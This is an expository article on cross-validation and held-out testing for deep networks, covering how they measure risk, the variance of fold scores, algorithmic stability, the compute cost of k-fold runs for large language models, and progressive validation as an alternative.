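# Cross-validation and held-out testing as checks for fragile deep networks: what they detect, what they cost and what is used instead

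## What do cross-validation and held-out tests measure?

Cross-validation and held-out testing are the two standard ways to estimate how well a machine-learning model will do on new data. In held-out testing, an analyst keeps some labelled examples out of training and scores the finished model on them. In cross-validation, the analyst repeats this several times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and averages the scores. Statisticians developed both methods for prediction formulas with a handful of coefficients. Engineers now face the same question with deep networks, which are built from many layers of simple arithmetic units and can contain billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

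A model is fragile if its performance falls sharply after a modest change in its training data, the randomness of its training, or its inputs. Whether a check can detect this depends on what it measures, which may be the learning procedure or a fitted model. The learning procedure is everything that turns a dataset into a model: the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the settings and the stopping rule. A fitted model is the network produced by a single run of that procedure.

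### Training, validation and test sets

Each labelled example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, such as "cat". Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers on the training examples mostly match the labels. The share that match is the training accuracy, which is a poor guide to the network's accuracy on new inputs. A program that stored every training example and looked up the answer would score 100% but couldn't answer for any other input.

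Real networks share some of the lookup table's problem. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, attributes this to noise. The accidents of a training set, such as a mislabelled picture or an unusual run of patients, shape the model and are still there when the analyst scores it on the same set. In 1986, the statistician Bradley Efron named the resulting gap between training error and error on new data "optimism".

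The usual remedy is to split the data three ways. The training set fits the weights. The validation set serves for choices between candidates, such as how many layers to use or when to stop training. The test set serves for one final measurement. Validation and test sets are both held-out sets, and the reason for having two of them is that choosing spoils a score. If an analyst tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, the winner probably had some luck as well as some merit, so its score is too high. A test set escapes this as long as nobody chooses anything by it. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, describes a cautious statistician who sets part of the sample aside without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". (Usage varies: many statisticians say "validation sample" for any held-out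 set.)

### Risk, and how precisely a held-out set measures it

The quantity that all of these scores try to estimate is the risk. To define it, an analyst first picks a loss function L, which turns a prediction and the true answer into a number for how bad the prediction was. For classification the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical predictions it is often the squared error. The risk of a fitted model f is its expected loss on a new example (X, Y) from the same source as the training data:

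```
R(f) = E[ L( f(X), Y ) ]
```

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is just the probability of a mistake, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Two features of this definition matter for fragility. First, risk is an average, so a disastrous answer on one input in a million barely changes it. Second, the new examples must be independent draws from the distribution that produced the training data (in-distribution). Arlot and Celisse (2009) point out in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that data splitting assumes little else, which is why it works with almost any algorithm.

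A held-out score is an estimate of the risk from finitely many examples, so it comes with sampling error. Suppose the model's true accuracy is p and the test set has m independent examples. Each example is then a coin toss that comes up "correct" with probability p, and the standard error of the measured accuracy (its typical distance from p) is

```
sqrt( p(1 − p) / m )
```

For p = 0.90 and m = 100, the standard error is sqrt(0.09/100) = 0.03. About 95% of such test sets would give a score within two standard errors of p, between 0.84 and 0.96. With a hundred times as many examples (m = 10,000), the standard error falls tenfold to 0.003 and the range narrows to between 0.894 and 0.906. The formula treats the fitted model as fixed, so it covers variation in which test examples were drawn but not variation in training. A score of 0.900 ± 0.003 therefore doesn't show what a second run of the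 same training procedure would have scored.

### How much data to hold out

Examples held out for testing cannot be used for training. Holding out more of them makes the score more precise but leaves the model less to learn from, so the model being scored is worse.

*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) compares a linear formula with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at predicting the ages of 4,177 abalone (a shellfish) from eight measurements. When trained on half the animals, the forest had a mean squared error of 5.06 on the rest. Its error fell to 4.67 when it was trained on four fifths of the animals, and to 4.64 when it was trained on all but one. The linear formula's error barely changed across the same three training sizes, at 4.96, 4.94 and 4.94. The forest is the more flexible model and still improves with extra data after the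 linear formula has nearly stopped improving.

McAlinn and Takanashi's rule picks the held-out size that minimises the estimated loss plus a bound on the variance of that estimate. The best size was between 221 and 951 animals for the linear formula and between 143 and 450 for the forest, depending on how noisy they assumed the ages to be. Holding out a fifth of the data (835 animals), as is common, was too much for the forest at every noise level they tried. Across five datasets, the best choice mostly corresponded to between 4 and 20 folds. These figures deserve some caution because the analyst has to supply the noise level, and giving loss and variance equal weight is a convention. They did not try deep networks, for which they concede the calculation may require too much computation.

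When data is plentiful, holding out enough examples for a precise test usually leaves plenty for training. Out of a million labelled images, a test set of 10,000 uses 1% of the data and measures an accuracy of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.003. With 500 patients, holding out 100 uses a fifth of the data and still leaves a standard error of 0.03. Cross-validation is most useful for small datasets like this, because it lets every example serve for both training and testing.

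### The k-fold procedure and its variants

In k-fold cross-validation, with k usually 5 or 10, the analyst does the following:

1. Shuffle the n examples and divide them into k parts of equal size, the folds.
2. Set the first fold aside and run the whole learning procedure, from scratch, on the other k − 1 folds.
3. Compute the loss of the resulting model on each example in the fold set aside.
4. Do the same with each remaining fold set aside in turn. There are now k models, and every example has one loss, from a model that did not train on it.
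5. Average the n losses.

As a formula, with f₋ⱼ for the model trained without fold j:

```
CV = (1/n) · Σ (folds j = 1 to k)  Σ (examples i in fold j)  L( f₋ⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ )
```

With 1,000 examples and k = 5, the analyst trains five models, each on 800 examples, and tests each on the other 200. Normally the analyst then discards the five models and trains a final one on all 1,000 examples.

In five-fold cross-validation, each of the five models is trained on less data than the final one will be. Arlot and Celisse show that the expected value of the estimate depends only on the size of the training sets, not on the number of splits averaged. So five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples estimates the risk of the recipe at 800 examples, which is usually a little higher than its risk at 1,000. They say "usually" because some algorithms are not guaranteed to improve with more data.

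Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each fold is a single example (k = n) and each model trains on all the other examples. Stone observed that the result strictly applies to samples of size n − 1, but considered this minor compared with the gain in realism over a training score. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) note that cross-validation's low bias often comes with high variability, and leave-one-out also requires training n models. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who gave an early description of the method in 1968, wrote that it "squeezes the data almost dry" but warned about the computation it requires.

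Stratified cross-validation changes only the first step, splitting the examples so that each fold has about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, stratifying them into ten folds puts five tumour scans in each. Random folds will also hold five on average, but some may hold two and others nine, and a detection rate measured on two tumours means very little.

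Nested cross-validation deals with the choice of settings. If the analyst runs k-fold cross-validation for fifty settings and reports the best result, that number is too high for the same reason as before: the folds have done the work of a validation set. The nested version puts the choice inside the loop. For each outer fold, the analyst

- sets the fold aside,
- runs a complete second cross-validation on the remaining data to pick the settings,
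- retrains on all of that remaining data with the settings picked,
- and only then scores the model on the outer fold.

The average over the outer folds scores the recipe including its search for settings, and different outer folds may well end up with different settings. Stone described a version of this in 1974, which he called a "two-deep" analysis. It omits one example to assess the recipe and then a second to choose the settings.

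### Where the method came from

Psychologists were the first to encounter the problem. In 1931 Selmer Larson split an educational dataset at random and found that regression formulas fitted to one half did worse on the other. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) credits Charles Mosier with what amounts to two-fold cross-validation in 1951. Stone added a single scheme that used leave-one-out both to choose a predictor and to assess one. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said has "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

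Seymour Geisser reached similar ideas independently, and Arlot and Celisse credit him with introducing the k-fold version in 1975 as an alternative to leave-one-out that needs less computation. His motive was partly philosophical. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued that statisticians spent too much effort on statements about parameters, such as the coefficients of a formula, and should turn to statements about observable things. This view suits deep networks, since people rarely care about the value of an individual weight.

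### One fitted model or a learning procedure

A test set scores one fitted model, and the score is direct evidence about the network in use if that is the model tested. Cross-validation instead evaluates a learning procedure by testing k models, none of which is put into use. Lei defines the two targets separately, as the risk of the model fitted to this particular dataset and the average of that risk over all datasets of the same size that the source might have produced.

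Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in one classical setting the cross-validation score on a dataset carries no information specific to the model trained on it. The model is a linear formula fitted by least squares, and the true relation is linear with normally distributed noise. If the inputs are fixed and only the noise in the answers varies, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted formula's true error. A formula that happens to be worse than average is therefore no more likely to have a high score. The score from a second dataset, with the same inputs and freshly drawn answers, would estimate the formula's error equally well.

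The proof relies on special features of least squares, so it does not transfer to deep networks. What does transfer is the plain fact that the k models are different models from the final one, and some further argument has to link them. Lei presents such an argument, building on work by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff from 2002, and it rests on stability, meaning that the procedure gives nearly the same result when its training data change slightly. For leave-one-out with the 0-or-1 loss, and a procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, the bound is

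```
expected squared gap  ≤  1/n + 6ε
```

where the gap is the distance between the cross-validation score and the true risk of the model trained on everything, and ε is the probability that removing one training example changes whether the procedure gets a fresh example right. Put in n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 and the right-hand side is 0.0061, a typical gap of up to 8 percentage points. With ε near zero it drops to 1 point.

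This is compatible with the least-squares result, because the score and the true risk can both lie close to the long-run average while deviating from it in unrelated ways. But the bound guarantees that cross-validation describes the specific model being assessed only to the extent that the procedure is stable under small changes to the training sample, and when fragility is the concern, that stability is one of the things in doubt.

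A similar mistake can happen with a single split. Some analysts train a model on 80% of the data, test it on the other 20%, and then retrain on all the data before release. The test score measures the discarded model and, like a cross-validation score, is only indirect evidence about the released one.

Whether the performance of one trained network or of the training procedure matters more depends on the use. A company that trains one network and runs it for two years needs to know how that network performs. A hospital that retrains every month on new records, using the same procedure, has more reason to care about the procedure because it can't yet test next month's model.

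### Four kinds of fragility

Both checks are good at catching overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and much worse on new ones from the same source. What else they can detect depends on what varies between scores. The table assumes ordinary random splits of a single dataset.

| Fragility to | The modest change | Held-out test of one model | k-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
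| the training sample | somewhat different training examples from the same source | no | yes, in the spread of the fold scores |
| the seed | different random choices during training | no | only mixed with the effect of the sample |
| distribution shift | inputs from another place, time or instrument | no | no |
| worst-case inputs | a small alteration picked to cause an error | no | no |

A single held-out test uses one training sample, so it can't show how much the score would change with a different one. Cross-validation varies the sample, but the average score hides differences between folds. Folds at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 have the same mean as five folds at 0.90. Using more folds also tests the procedure against smaller changes in the training data. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. With ten folds they share eight ninths, and with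 leave-one-out they share all but one.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If each fold trains with its own seed, a low score on one fold may come from the examples left out of training or from an unlucky seed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Separating the two causes requires repeated runs on the same data with different seeds, which neither cross-validation nor held-out testing includes.

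Held-out tests can miss failures under distribution shift because risk is defined over examples from the same source as the training data. Shuffling a dataset before splitting it makes the held-out examples resemble the training examples even in accidental ways. If all the photographs came from one camera, a network can score perfectly on the test set and still fail on photographs from a second camera. Adding folds does not help, because every fold contains only photographs from the first camera.

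Cross-validation and held-out tests miss worst-case inputs because they estimate risk, which is an average over ordinary draws. If a network always fails on a kind of input that occurs once in 100,000 cases, a test set of 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing one. A single such error would lower the measured accuracy by 0.0001, a thirtieth of the standard error at an accuracy of 0.90. A random split of the original photographs will never contain an image that somebody has altered pixel by pixel until the network gets it wrong.

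## What does variation across folds reveal about a model?

Common advice is to look at the separate fold scores as well as their average, and to treat the model as fragile if the scores differ a lot. Suppose five-fold cross-validation of an image classifier gives accuracies of 0.91, 0.89, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.90. The mean is 0.884 and the standard deviation is 0.036. The fourth fold's low score looks like a sign of fragility, but whether it is one depends on how many examples each fold contains.

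With 100 examples per fold, the standard error of a measured accuracy is sqrt(0.884 × 0.116 / 100) = 0.032. Five networks with the same true accuracy would typically show a spread of about that size, so the observed spread of 0.036 is not unusual. A chi-squared test, which checks whether several proportions could share one underlying value, gives a probability of about 27% that a spread at least this large would arise by chance. The network made 18 errors in the fourth fold and about 10 in each of the others, and a difference of about eight images is a poor reason to redesign a model.

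With 2,000 examples per fold, the standard error falls to 0.007, and the fourth fold lies about nine standard errors below the mean. The network made 360 errors on that fold, compared with an average of 200 on the others. Random variation in the test examples cannot plausibly account for that difference, so it needs another explanation.

Five scores are also too few to measure a spread well. Even if the fold scores were independent and normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.036 would be compatible with a true one from 0.022 to 0.105. Similar scores on small folds are also weak evidence of robustness. If the networks' true accuracies varied from fold to fold with a standard deviation of 0.02, folds of 100 examples would show a total spread of about 0.038, compared with 0.032 if the true accuracies did not vary. That difference is too small to detect with five scores.

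### Test examples, training data and seeds

In the version with 2,000 examples per fold, the fourth score may be low because the held-out images are hard, because the other four folds make a poor training set, or because the seed was unlucky, since cross-validation changes all three at once.

An analyst can isolate the seed's effect by training several times on the same four folds, changing only the seed, and scoring each run on held-out fold 4. If nine of ten runs score about 0.90 and only the original scores 0.82, the seed was responsible, and the learning procedure sometimes produces a bad network from good data. This fragility matters to anyone who plans to train once and release the result. If all ten runs score about 0.82, the cause lies in the data.

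Repeating the training with different seeds cannot show whether the fourth network's low score comes from its training images or its held-out images. To find out, the analyst needs a separate test set that none of the five networks trained on. If the fourth network does as well on that set as the others, its held-out fold was harder, perhaps because it contained a batch of mislabelled images. If it does worse, the network itself is worse, for example because the fourth fold held most of the examples of a rare class, leaving few to train on.

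Differences between seeds need the same caution as differences between folds. Suppose 10% of the held-out images are borderline, each run has an even and independent chance of getting each of these right, and all runs agree on the rest. No run is better than another, but their accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 0.0035 on 2,000 images and 0.016 on 100. An analyst who keeps the best-scoring seed is then choosing mostly by luck, and has used the fold as a validation set.

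*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared sources of variation in deep-learning results. Most evaluations at the time varied only the random initial weights, which contributed a small part of the variance. Their effect was about as large as the fluctuations left over after tuning the settings, and much smaller than the effect of changing how the data were split into training and test sets. The study recommended randomising as many sources of variation as possible and using several random splits instead of one fixed test set.

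That result undermines the habit of running five seeds on one split and reporting the spread as the full uncertainty, because the spread leaves out variation between splits, which is the larger source. It doesn't prove that networks are more sensitive to their training data than to their seeds, since a new split also brings new test examples, and the noise from those examples is included in the variation between splits. The result also dates from 2021, and the balance may differ for the much larger networks that engineers train now.

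### Why the folds are not independent

Analysts often divide the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds and call the result the standard error of the average. In the example this gives 0.036/√5 = 0.016. The calculation assumes that the fold scores are independent, but they aren't, because each example is tested once and also used to train the k − 1 networks tested on the other folds. An unusual example can therefore raise the error in its own fold and distort those other networks.

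Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet worked out in 2004 what this dependence does to the variance of the cross-validation average. As Bates and colleagues present it, three numbers are enough:

```
Var(CV) = (1/n)·a₁ + ((n/k − 1)/n)·a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n)·a₃
```

Here a₁ is the variance of the loss on a single example, a₂ is the covariance between the losses on two examples in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance for two examples in different folds. The usual standard error sets both covariances to zero, but they have much larger multipliers than a₁. With 500 examples and five folds, the variance of the average loss is 0.002a₁ + 0.198a₂ + 0.8a₃. If a₁ is 0.1025, as it is for an accuracy of 0.884, and both covariances are 0.0001, about a thousandth of a₁, including them raises the standard error of the average from 0.014 to 0.017.

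Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists that uses only one run of cross-validation, so estimating the covariances from that run's fold results can't provide one. The variance is the expected square of the average minus the square of its expected value. The square of the observed average is an unbiased estimate of the first part. An unbiased estimate of the second would normally come from multiplying two independent results, but training data link every pair of results in a single run. This explains where the difficulty lies but is not the full proof. Biased estimates are still possible, as are estimates that rely on further assumptions or more training runs.

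Confidence intervals based on the usual variance formula can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 input features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Intervals built to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Having so few examples and so many features makes this a hard case, and the factor will differ on other problems.

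Their remedy repeats cross-validation inside many random subsets of the data and measures how far its estimates fall from results on fresh held-out data. They call it nested cross-validation, but it measures uncertainty, whereas the older method of that name is used to choose settings. It brought coverage close to the intended level in many of their examples, but it may need more than 1,000 random splits, each with about k fits, which is far too many for a deep network.

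A wider interval may still describe the average error of models fitted to different possible training sets, rather than the error of the one fitted model. Bates and colleagues extended their least-squares result beyond fixed inputs, showing that the correlation between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's error goes to zero as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Uncertainty about one fitted model's error therefore also includes how far that error is from the average. This extra uncertainty also applies to an estimate from a single split if the analyst later refits the model on all the data.

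### Why the number of folds hardly changes the variance

Textbook advice often warns that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets are nearly identical. The overlap is real, but O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that it does not have the supposed effect. They track how much weight each example has in the final average when it is tested (v) and when it trains (w), with each set of weights adding up to one. To first order, meaning that only the effects of single examples count, the variance is

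```
σ_V² · Σ vᵢ²  +  σ_T² · Σ wᵢ²  +  2γ · Σ vᵢwᵢ
```

The constant σ_V² measures how much the loss varies between test examples, σ_T² measures how much one training example changes the network's expected performance, and γ is the covariance of these two influences for the same example. The exact identity adds terms for the joint effects of pairs, triples and larger groups of examples, and it holds at every sample size.

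In k-fold cross-validation, each example is tested once, so its testing weight is 1/n. Its training weight is also 1/n for any k. With five folds, an example helps train four networks, each of which has 0.8n training examples and contributes a fifth of the average, so the weight is 4 × (1/5) / (0.8n) = 1/n. With leave-one-out, it helps train n − 1 networks, each of which has n − 1 training examples and contributes 1/n of the average, so the weight is again 1/n. Summed over all examples, the squared testing weights, the squared training weights and the products of the two each come to 1/n, so the first-order variance is (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n for any k.

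This requires that the joint effects carry little variance and that the constants settle to the same values at the training sizes being compared. The second condition can fail if, for instance, the analyst sets a penalty based on the size of the full dataset and keeps it when training on only part of the data. Under somewhat stronger conditions, including a sampling variance that does not rise with the size of the training set, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme. The first-order result means that variance is a weak reason to choose between five and ten folds. A better basis for the choice is that ten folds train each model on more of the data but require more computation.

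Random splits do worse than folds for the same number of training runs. If an analyst draws ten 90/10 splits at random, some examples are tested three times and others never. By O'Connell and Speiser's formulas, this makes the testing term 1.9 times as large as in ten-fold cross-validation. For anyone following the advice to use several splits, it is probably better to make the test portions disjoint.

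Their decomposition also shows why repeating cross-validation can give false reassurance. Some analysts reshuffle the data, repeat five-fold cross-validation twenty times, and find that the twenty averages agree closely. This agreement shows that the assignment of examples to folds hardly matters, which was already true under these conditions. It does not show how much the result would change with a new dataset, and more repetitions will not reduce that part of the variance.

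The usual standard error, computed from the held-out losses, estimates only σ_V². O'Connell and Speiser describe a 2020 result by Bayle and colleagues that justifies this for a narrower target, the average true performance of the k models trained in that run. For the performance of the learning procedure in general, the standard error omits σ_T² + 2γ, which can be positive or negative. This omitted part is zero to first order when a smooth learner is scored by the same loss it minimised in training. Classifiers usually don't qualify for this exception, because they are trained on one loss and scored by accuracy. In a simulation that scored probabilities by their squared error, the omitted part made up 45% of the first-order variance.

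The identity applies to neural networks as well as simpler models if the seeds are fixed or averaged over, so variance from the seeds has to be added separately. Whether the joint effects are small enough in a deep network is still an open question. O'Connell and Speiser's main simulations are little help here because they used a simple smoothing method with two inputs and 250 to 1,000 examples. Even there, the first-order formula alone was off by up to 23% from the measured variance, although adding the pair terms brought every prediction within about 6%.

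### Algorithmic stability and how far data can test it

The theory that connects cross-validation to the final model relies largely on algorithmic stability, which here means that removing one training example hardly changes a procedure's predictions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, distinguish two versions. With f for the model trained on everything and f₋ᵢ for the model trained without example i, they are

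```
at a new input:            sqrt( E[ (f(X) − f₋ᵢ(X))² ] )
at the removed example:    E[ |f(Xᵢ) − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| ]
```

Removing one training example can have little effect on a model's answers to new queries but a large effect on its answer for the removed example. One case is a program that answers every query with the label of the most similar training example. Removing one of 10,000 examples changes its answer to a new query only if that example was the most similar one, which happens on average once in 10,000 times. For the removed example itself, the program used to return the stored label and must now return the label of the most similar remaining example. If the labels are noisy, this change stays large however much data there is.

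The bound that goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff uses stability at new inputs to link the leave-one-out score to the final model. Bates and colleagues caution that stability may fail when there are few examples or many features.

Fold scores offer only indirect evidence of fragility. Two training sets in five-fold cross-validation differ in a quarter of their examples, a far bigger change than removing one example, so a clear drop in a large fold is a reason for suspicion. Similar scores prove less, because networks with the same accuracy can make errors on different examples. Two networks that are each right on 90% of a test set can disagree on as much as 20% of it. An analyst who already has five fold networks can run them all on a common test set and count the disagreements without any more training.

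An analyst could go further and test stability directly by deleting examples one at a time and retraining. This would measure the procedure's stability on the dataset at hand, but the definition averages over all the datasets that the source might have produced. Suppose a procedure behaves well on 95% of datasets and changes wildly on the other 5%. An analyst who tries it on one dataset has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reducing that chance below 5% requires 59 independent datasets (0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.048), each as large as the one the analyst means to use. Splitting 10,000 examples into 59 datasets would leave about 170 in each, so the test would only measure stability with 170 training examples.

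More computing power doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from a lack of data. An analyst can get around it by using knowledge of how the procedure works. Mathematicians have proved that some simple methods are stable, such as fitting a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum). A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so that proof doesn't apply.

### Can the training score do the same job?

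Iyengar and colleagues question whether k-fold cross-validation is worth running to estimate a model's performance. They compare it with the plug-in estimate, which is the model's score on its training data. They prove that, for a wide range of models, k-fold cross-validation has no advantage over the training score in the order of magnitude of its bias or in whether its intervals become reliable as the dataset grows.

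The training score is too optimistic, and the k-fold score is too pessimistic because its models train on less data. Suppose a model's predictions vary between training sets by an amount that shrinks like n^(−v), where n is the training set size, and their systematic error shrinks like n^(−b). The optimism of the training score is then of order n^(−2v), and the pessimism of k-fold is of order n^(−2c), where c is the smaller of v and b. The pessimism therefore never shrinks faster than the optimism, and it shrinks more slowly when b < v.

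Confidence intervals narrow like n^(−1/2). If a bias shrinks more slowly than that, the interval eventually closes in on the wrong value, and more data make things worse. Iyengar and colleagues saw this happen with a random forest on simulated data. They built intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time and recorded how often they did:

| Examples | Training score | Five-fold | Twenty-fold |
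|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| 4,800 | 86% | 47% | 63% |
| 19,200 | 86% | 34% | 45% |

The result is correct, but it depends on how little this forest memorises. Each tree was built from a subsample of n^0.4 examples, about 52 out of 19,200, so any one example had little influence on the forest's prediction for it. Another experiment used a method that chose an investment portfolio by averaging about 30 similar past cases. With 9,600 examples, the training-score intervals never contained the true value, while the five-fold intervals contained it 66% of the time and the leave-one-out intervals 89%. Under the theorem, training-score and five-fold intervals both count as unreliable, because it compares rates of shrinkage and ignores constants, but an analyst with 9,600 examples would much prefer the five-fold intervals to the training-score ones.

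The conditions exclude many deep networks. The theorems assume smooth losses, stability at new inputs, and either a fixed number of parameters while the data grow or predictions that average over similar training examples. A network with more weights than training examples fits neither description. For the slower-learning methods, using the training score also requires stability at the removed example, which a network that fits its training data perfectly generally lacks. For such a network, f(Xᵢ) equals the label Yᵢ, so the change at the removed example is the leave-one-out error, |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|. This error would have to vanish as the dataset grows, and with noisy labels it cannot. A network with 100% training accuracy also has a plug-in error of zero whether its accuracy on new images is 95% or 60%.

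Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge this for linear models with more features than examples, which can also fit their training data exactly. They add that the training score is unsuitable for choosing between models, because the most flexible model always scores best. They also note that k-fold's pessimistic estimates may be welcome when mistakes have serious consequences.

Cross-validation can still give poor error estimates in high dimensions, though. In a simulation of a linear model with a mild penalty on large coefficients, fitted to 1,800 examples with 1,200 features, neither the training-score intervals nor the five-fold intervals ever contained the true error. The five-fold estimate was too pessimistic, and even further off than the training score, because a model with so many coefficients gets much worse when it loses a fifth of its data. Leave-one-out had almost no bias, but it required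 1,800 fits and its intervals still contained the true error only 58% of the time.

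## Why is k-fold cross-validation rarely run on deep networks?

The reason usually given is that cross-validation repeats the training, which is the expensive part of building a deep network. How much this matters depends on the size of the network and how much of its training has to be repeated. Engineers also give reasons unrelated to expense, but these hold only in some settings.

### Counting the training runs

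Take one training run on all the data as the unit of cost. In k-fold cross-validation each model trains on (k − 1)/k of the examples. If the number of epochs (passes through the data) stays fixed, each fold costs (k − 1)/k of a full run, so the folds together cost

```
k × (k − 1)/k = k − 1
```

Training the final model on all the data adds one more run and brings the total to k, so five-fold cross-validation takes the compute of five full runs and leave-one-out takes n. (If the engineer fixes the number of weight updates instead of the epochs, every fold takes a full run and the total is k + 1.) A single 80/20 split takes 0.8 of a run, or 1.8 with a refit on all the data.

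Searching for good settings multiplies the training compute. Fifty trials on one 80/20 split take as much compute as 50 × 0.8 = 40 training runs on the full dataset, and retraining on all the data with the best settings brings the total to 41. With five folds, each trial takes the equivalent of four full runs, so the same search takes 201, including the final retraining.

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole hyperparameter search inside every outer fold. *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), gives the number of fits as Kₒ(Kᵢ|Λ| + 1), where Kₒ and Kᵢ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of candidate settings. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 candidates require 1,255 fits. Most of these train on 64% of the data (four fifths of four fifths), so the total computation equals that of 804 training runs on the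 full dataset. These fits are used only to estimate how well the training procedure performs, and producing a model to release takes the equivalent of another 201 full runs.

| Procedure | Fits | Full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split and a refit | 2 | 1.8 |
| Five folds and a refit | 6 | 5 |
| 50 settings on one 80/20 split and a refit | 51 | 41 |
| 50 settings on five folds and a refit | 251 | 201 |
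| 50 settings in nested five-by-five folds, then a final search and refit | 1,506 | 1,005 |

Repeating each fit with several seeds multiplies the number of runs, except for the final refit. With three seeds, the five-fold search rises from 201 runs to 601. The confidence intervals of Bates and colleagues require even more computation. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count 3,000 fits for a single choice of settings with five folds and the suggested 200 repeats, equivalent to about 2,000 full runs.

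### The bill for a large language model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that pretraining the 32-billion-weight version took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity.

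Five folds and a refit would have taken 5.25 million GPU-hours and 7.1 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this would have raised the cost from $2.1 million to $10.5 million. A full-size search over 50 settings with one split would take 43 million GPU-hours, about five times what the whole Olmo 3 project used for training and development. Five folds would raise that to 211 million. Developers avoid full-size searches with either method by trying out settings on smaller models or shorter runs and then training the large model once.

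Compute is a weaker objection to the five-fold run without a search. Morrison and colleagues found that development work, including experiments and failed runs, took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. The four extra runs for five folds would have taken 4.2 million, about 60% of that development budget. A laboratory that uses this much compute for development could run the folds, but it would have to give up most of the experiments it uses to choose the final model's data and settings. In return, it would learn how well an already chosen recipe works.

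Running folds in parallel saves time but not energy or money. *Apertus (2025)*, the technical report on a Swiss open-weight model, estimates that pretraining the version with 70 billion weights takes about 90 days on 4,096 processors and uses 5 gigawatt-hours. Five folds, each trained on four-fifths of the data, would take 360 days one after another, and the refit on all the data would take another 90. With six such clusters, the folds and the refit could run at the same time and finish in 90 days. Both schedules use 25 gigawatt-hours in total, and the processors cost the same to rent at a fixed hourly price. Hyperparameter searches gain less from parallel hardware, because many search programs wait for the results of earlier trials before proposing the next settings.

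### Large test sets and discarded models

When data is plentiful, a single held-out set already gives a precise score. An accuracy of 0.90 measured on a million test examples has a margin of error of about 0.0006, by the standard error formula. K-fold cross-validation would test on every example, but the smaller sampling error would rarely change a decision.

This argument fails when the examples that matter are scarce. If one scan in 1,000 shows a certain disease, a test set of 100,000 scans contains about 100 cases, and a detection rate of 0.90 measured on them has a standard error of 0.03. Five-fold cross-validation over 500,000 scans would test on all of the roughly 500 cases and reduce the standard error to about 0.013. A larger test set also doesn't show whether the network is fragile to changes in the training data or the random seed.

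Cross-validation would not help when the test set is a small external benchmark. MBPP, a widely used benchmark, contains 974 programming problems. A language model that did not train on those problems can already be tested on all of them, so splitting its pretraining data into folds would not add any test problems.

Engineers also object that the models trained during cross-validation are not the model they will release. This is a good objection when they need to know whether one particular network is safe to use, though it applies equally to testing on a single split and then refitting, which many of the same engineers accept. The objection matters little when they are choosing between two training recipes.

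Some teams avoid the problem by releasing the models trained during cross-validation. nnU-Net, a program by Fabian Isensee and colleagues that configures networks for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, trains five networks by default, one per fold, and averages their predictions on new scans. Averaging usually helps, but four of the five networks have trained on each scan in the dataset, so only a separate test set can measure the combined model's performance.

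### Progressive validation

Large language models often see most of their training text only once. Each new batch is then unseen data until the moment the model learns from it, and the training program computes the model's loss on the batch anyway, because it needs that loss to work out the update. Averaging the losses recorded before each update is called progressive validation. For T batches, with fₜ₋₁ for the model just before it learns from batch t, the estimate is

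```
PV = (1/T) · Σ (t = 1 to T)  L( fₜ₋₁, batch t )
```

Progressive validation requires no extra computation and uses all the data for training. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and John Langford analysed it in 1999 as an alternative to the ordinary hold-out method.

The average loss over the full run covers a series of models, most of them worse than the last one, so engineers look at the most recent losses. The Apertus run used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its last thousandth contains 15 billion. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, but the sampling error is still tiny. These losses are better evidence about one particular network than five-fold cross-validation, because they come from the run that produced that network.

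The training loss on each new batch can serve as a held-out test only if the model hasn't already trained on the same text. Web text contains many copies, so a new batch may include a news story that the model has already seen from another site. If training makes five passes through the data, only the first fifth of the updates use unseen batches, and those losses measure the model when it is weakest. If the developers change the mix of text towards the end of training, the loss may fall because the new text is easier to predict.

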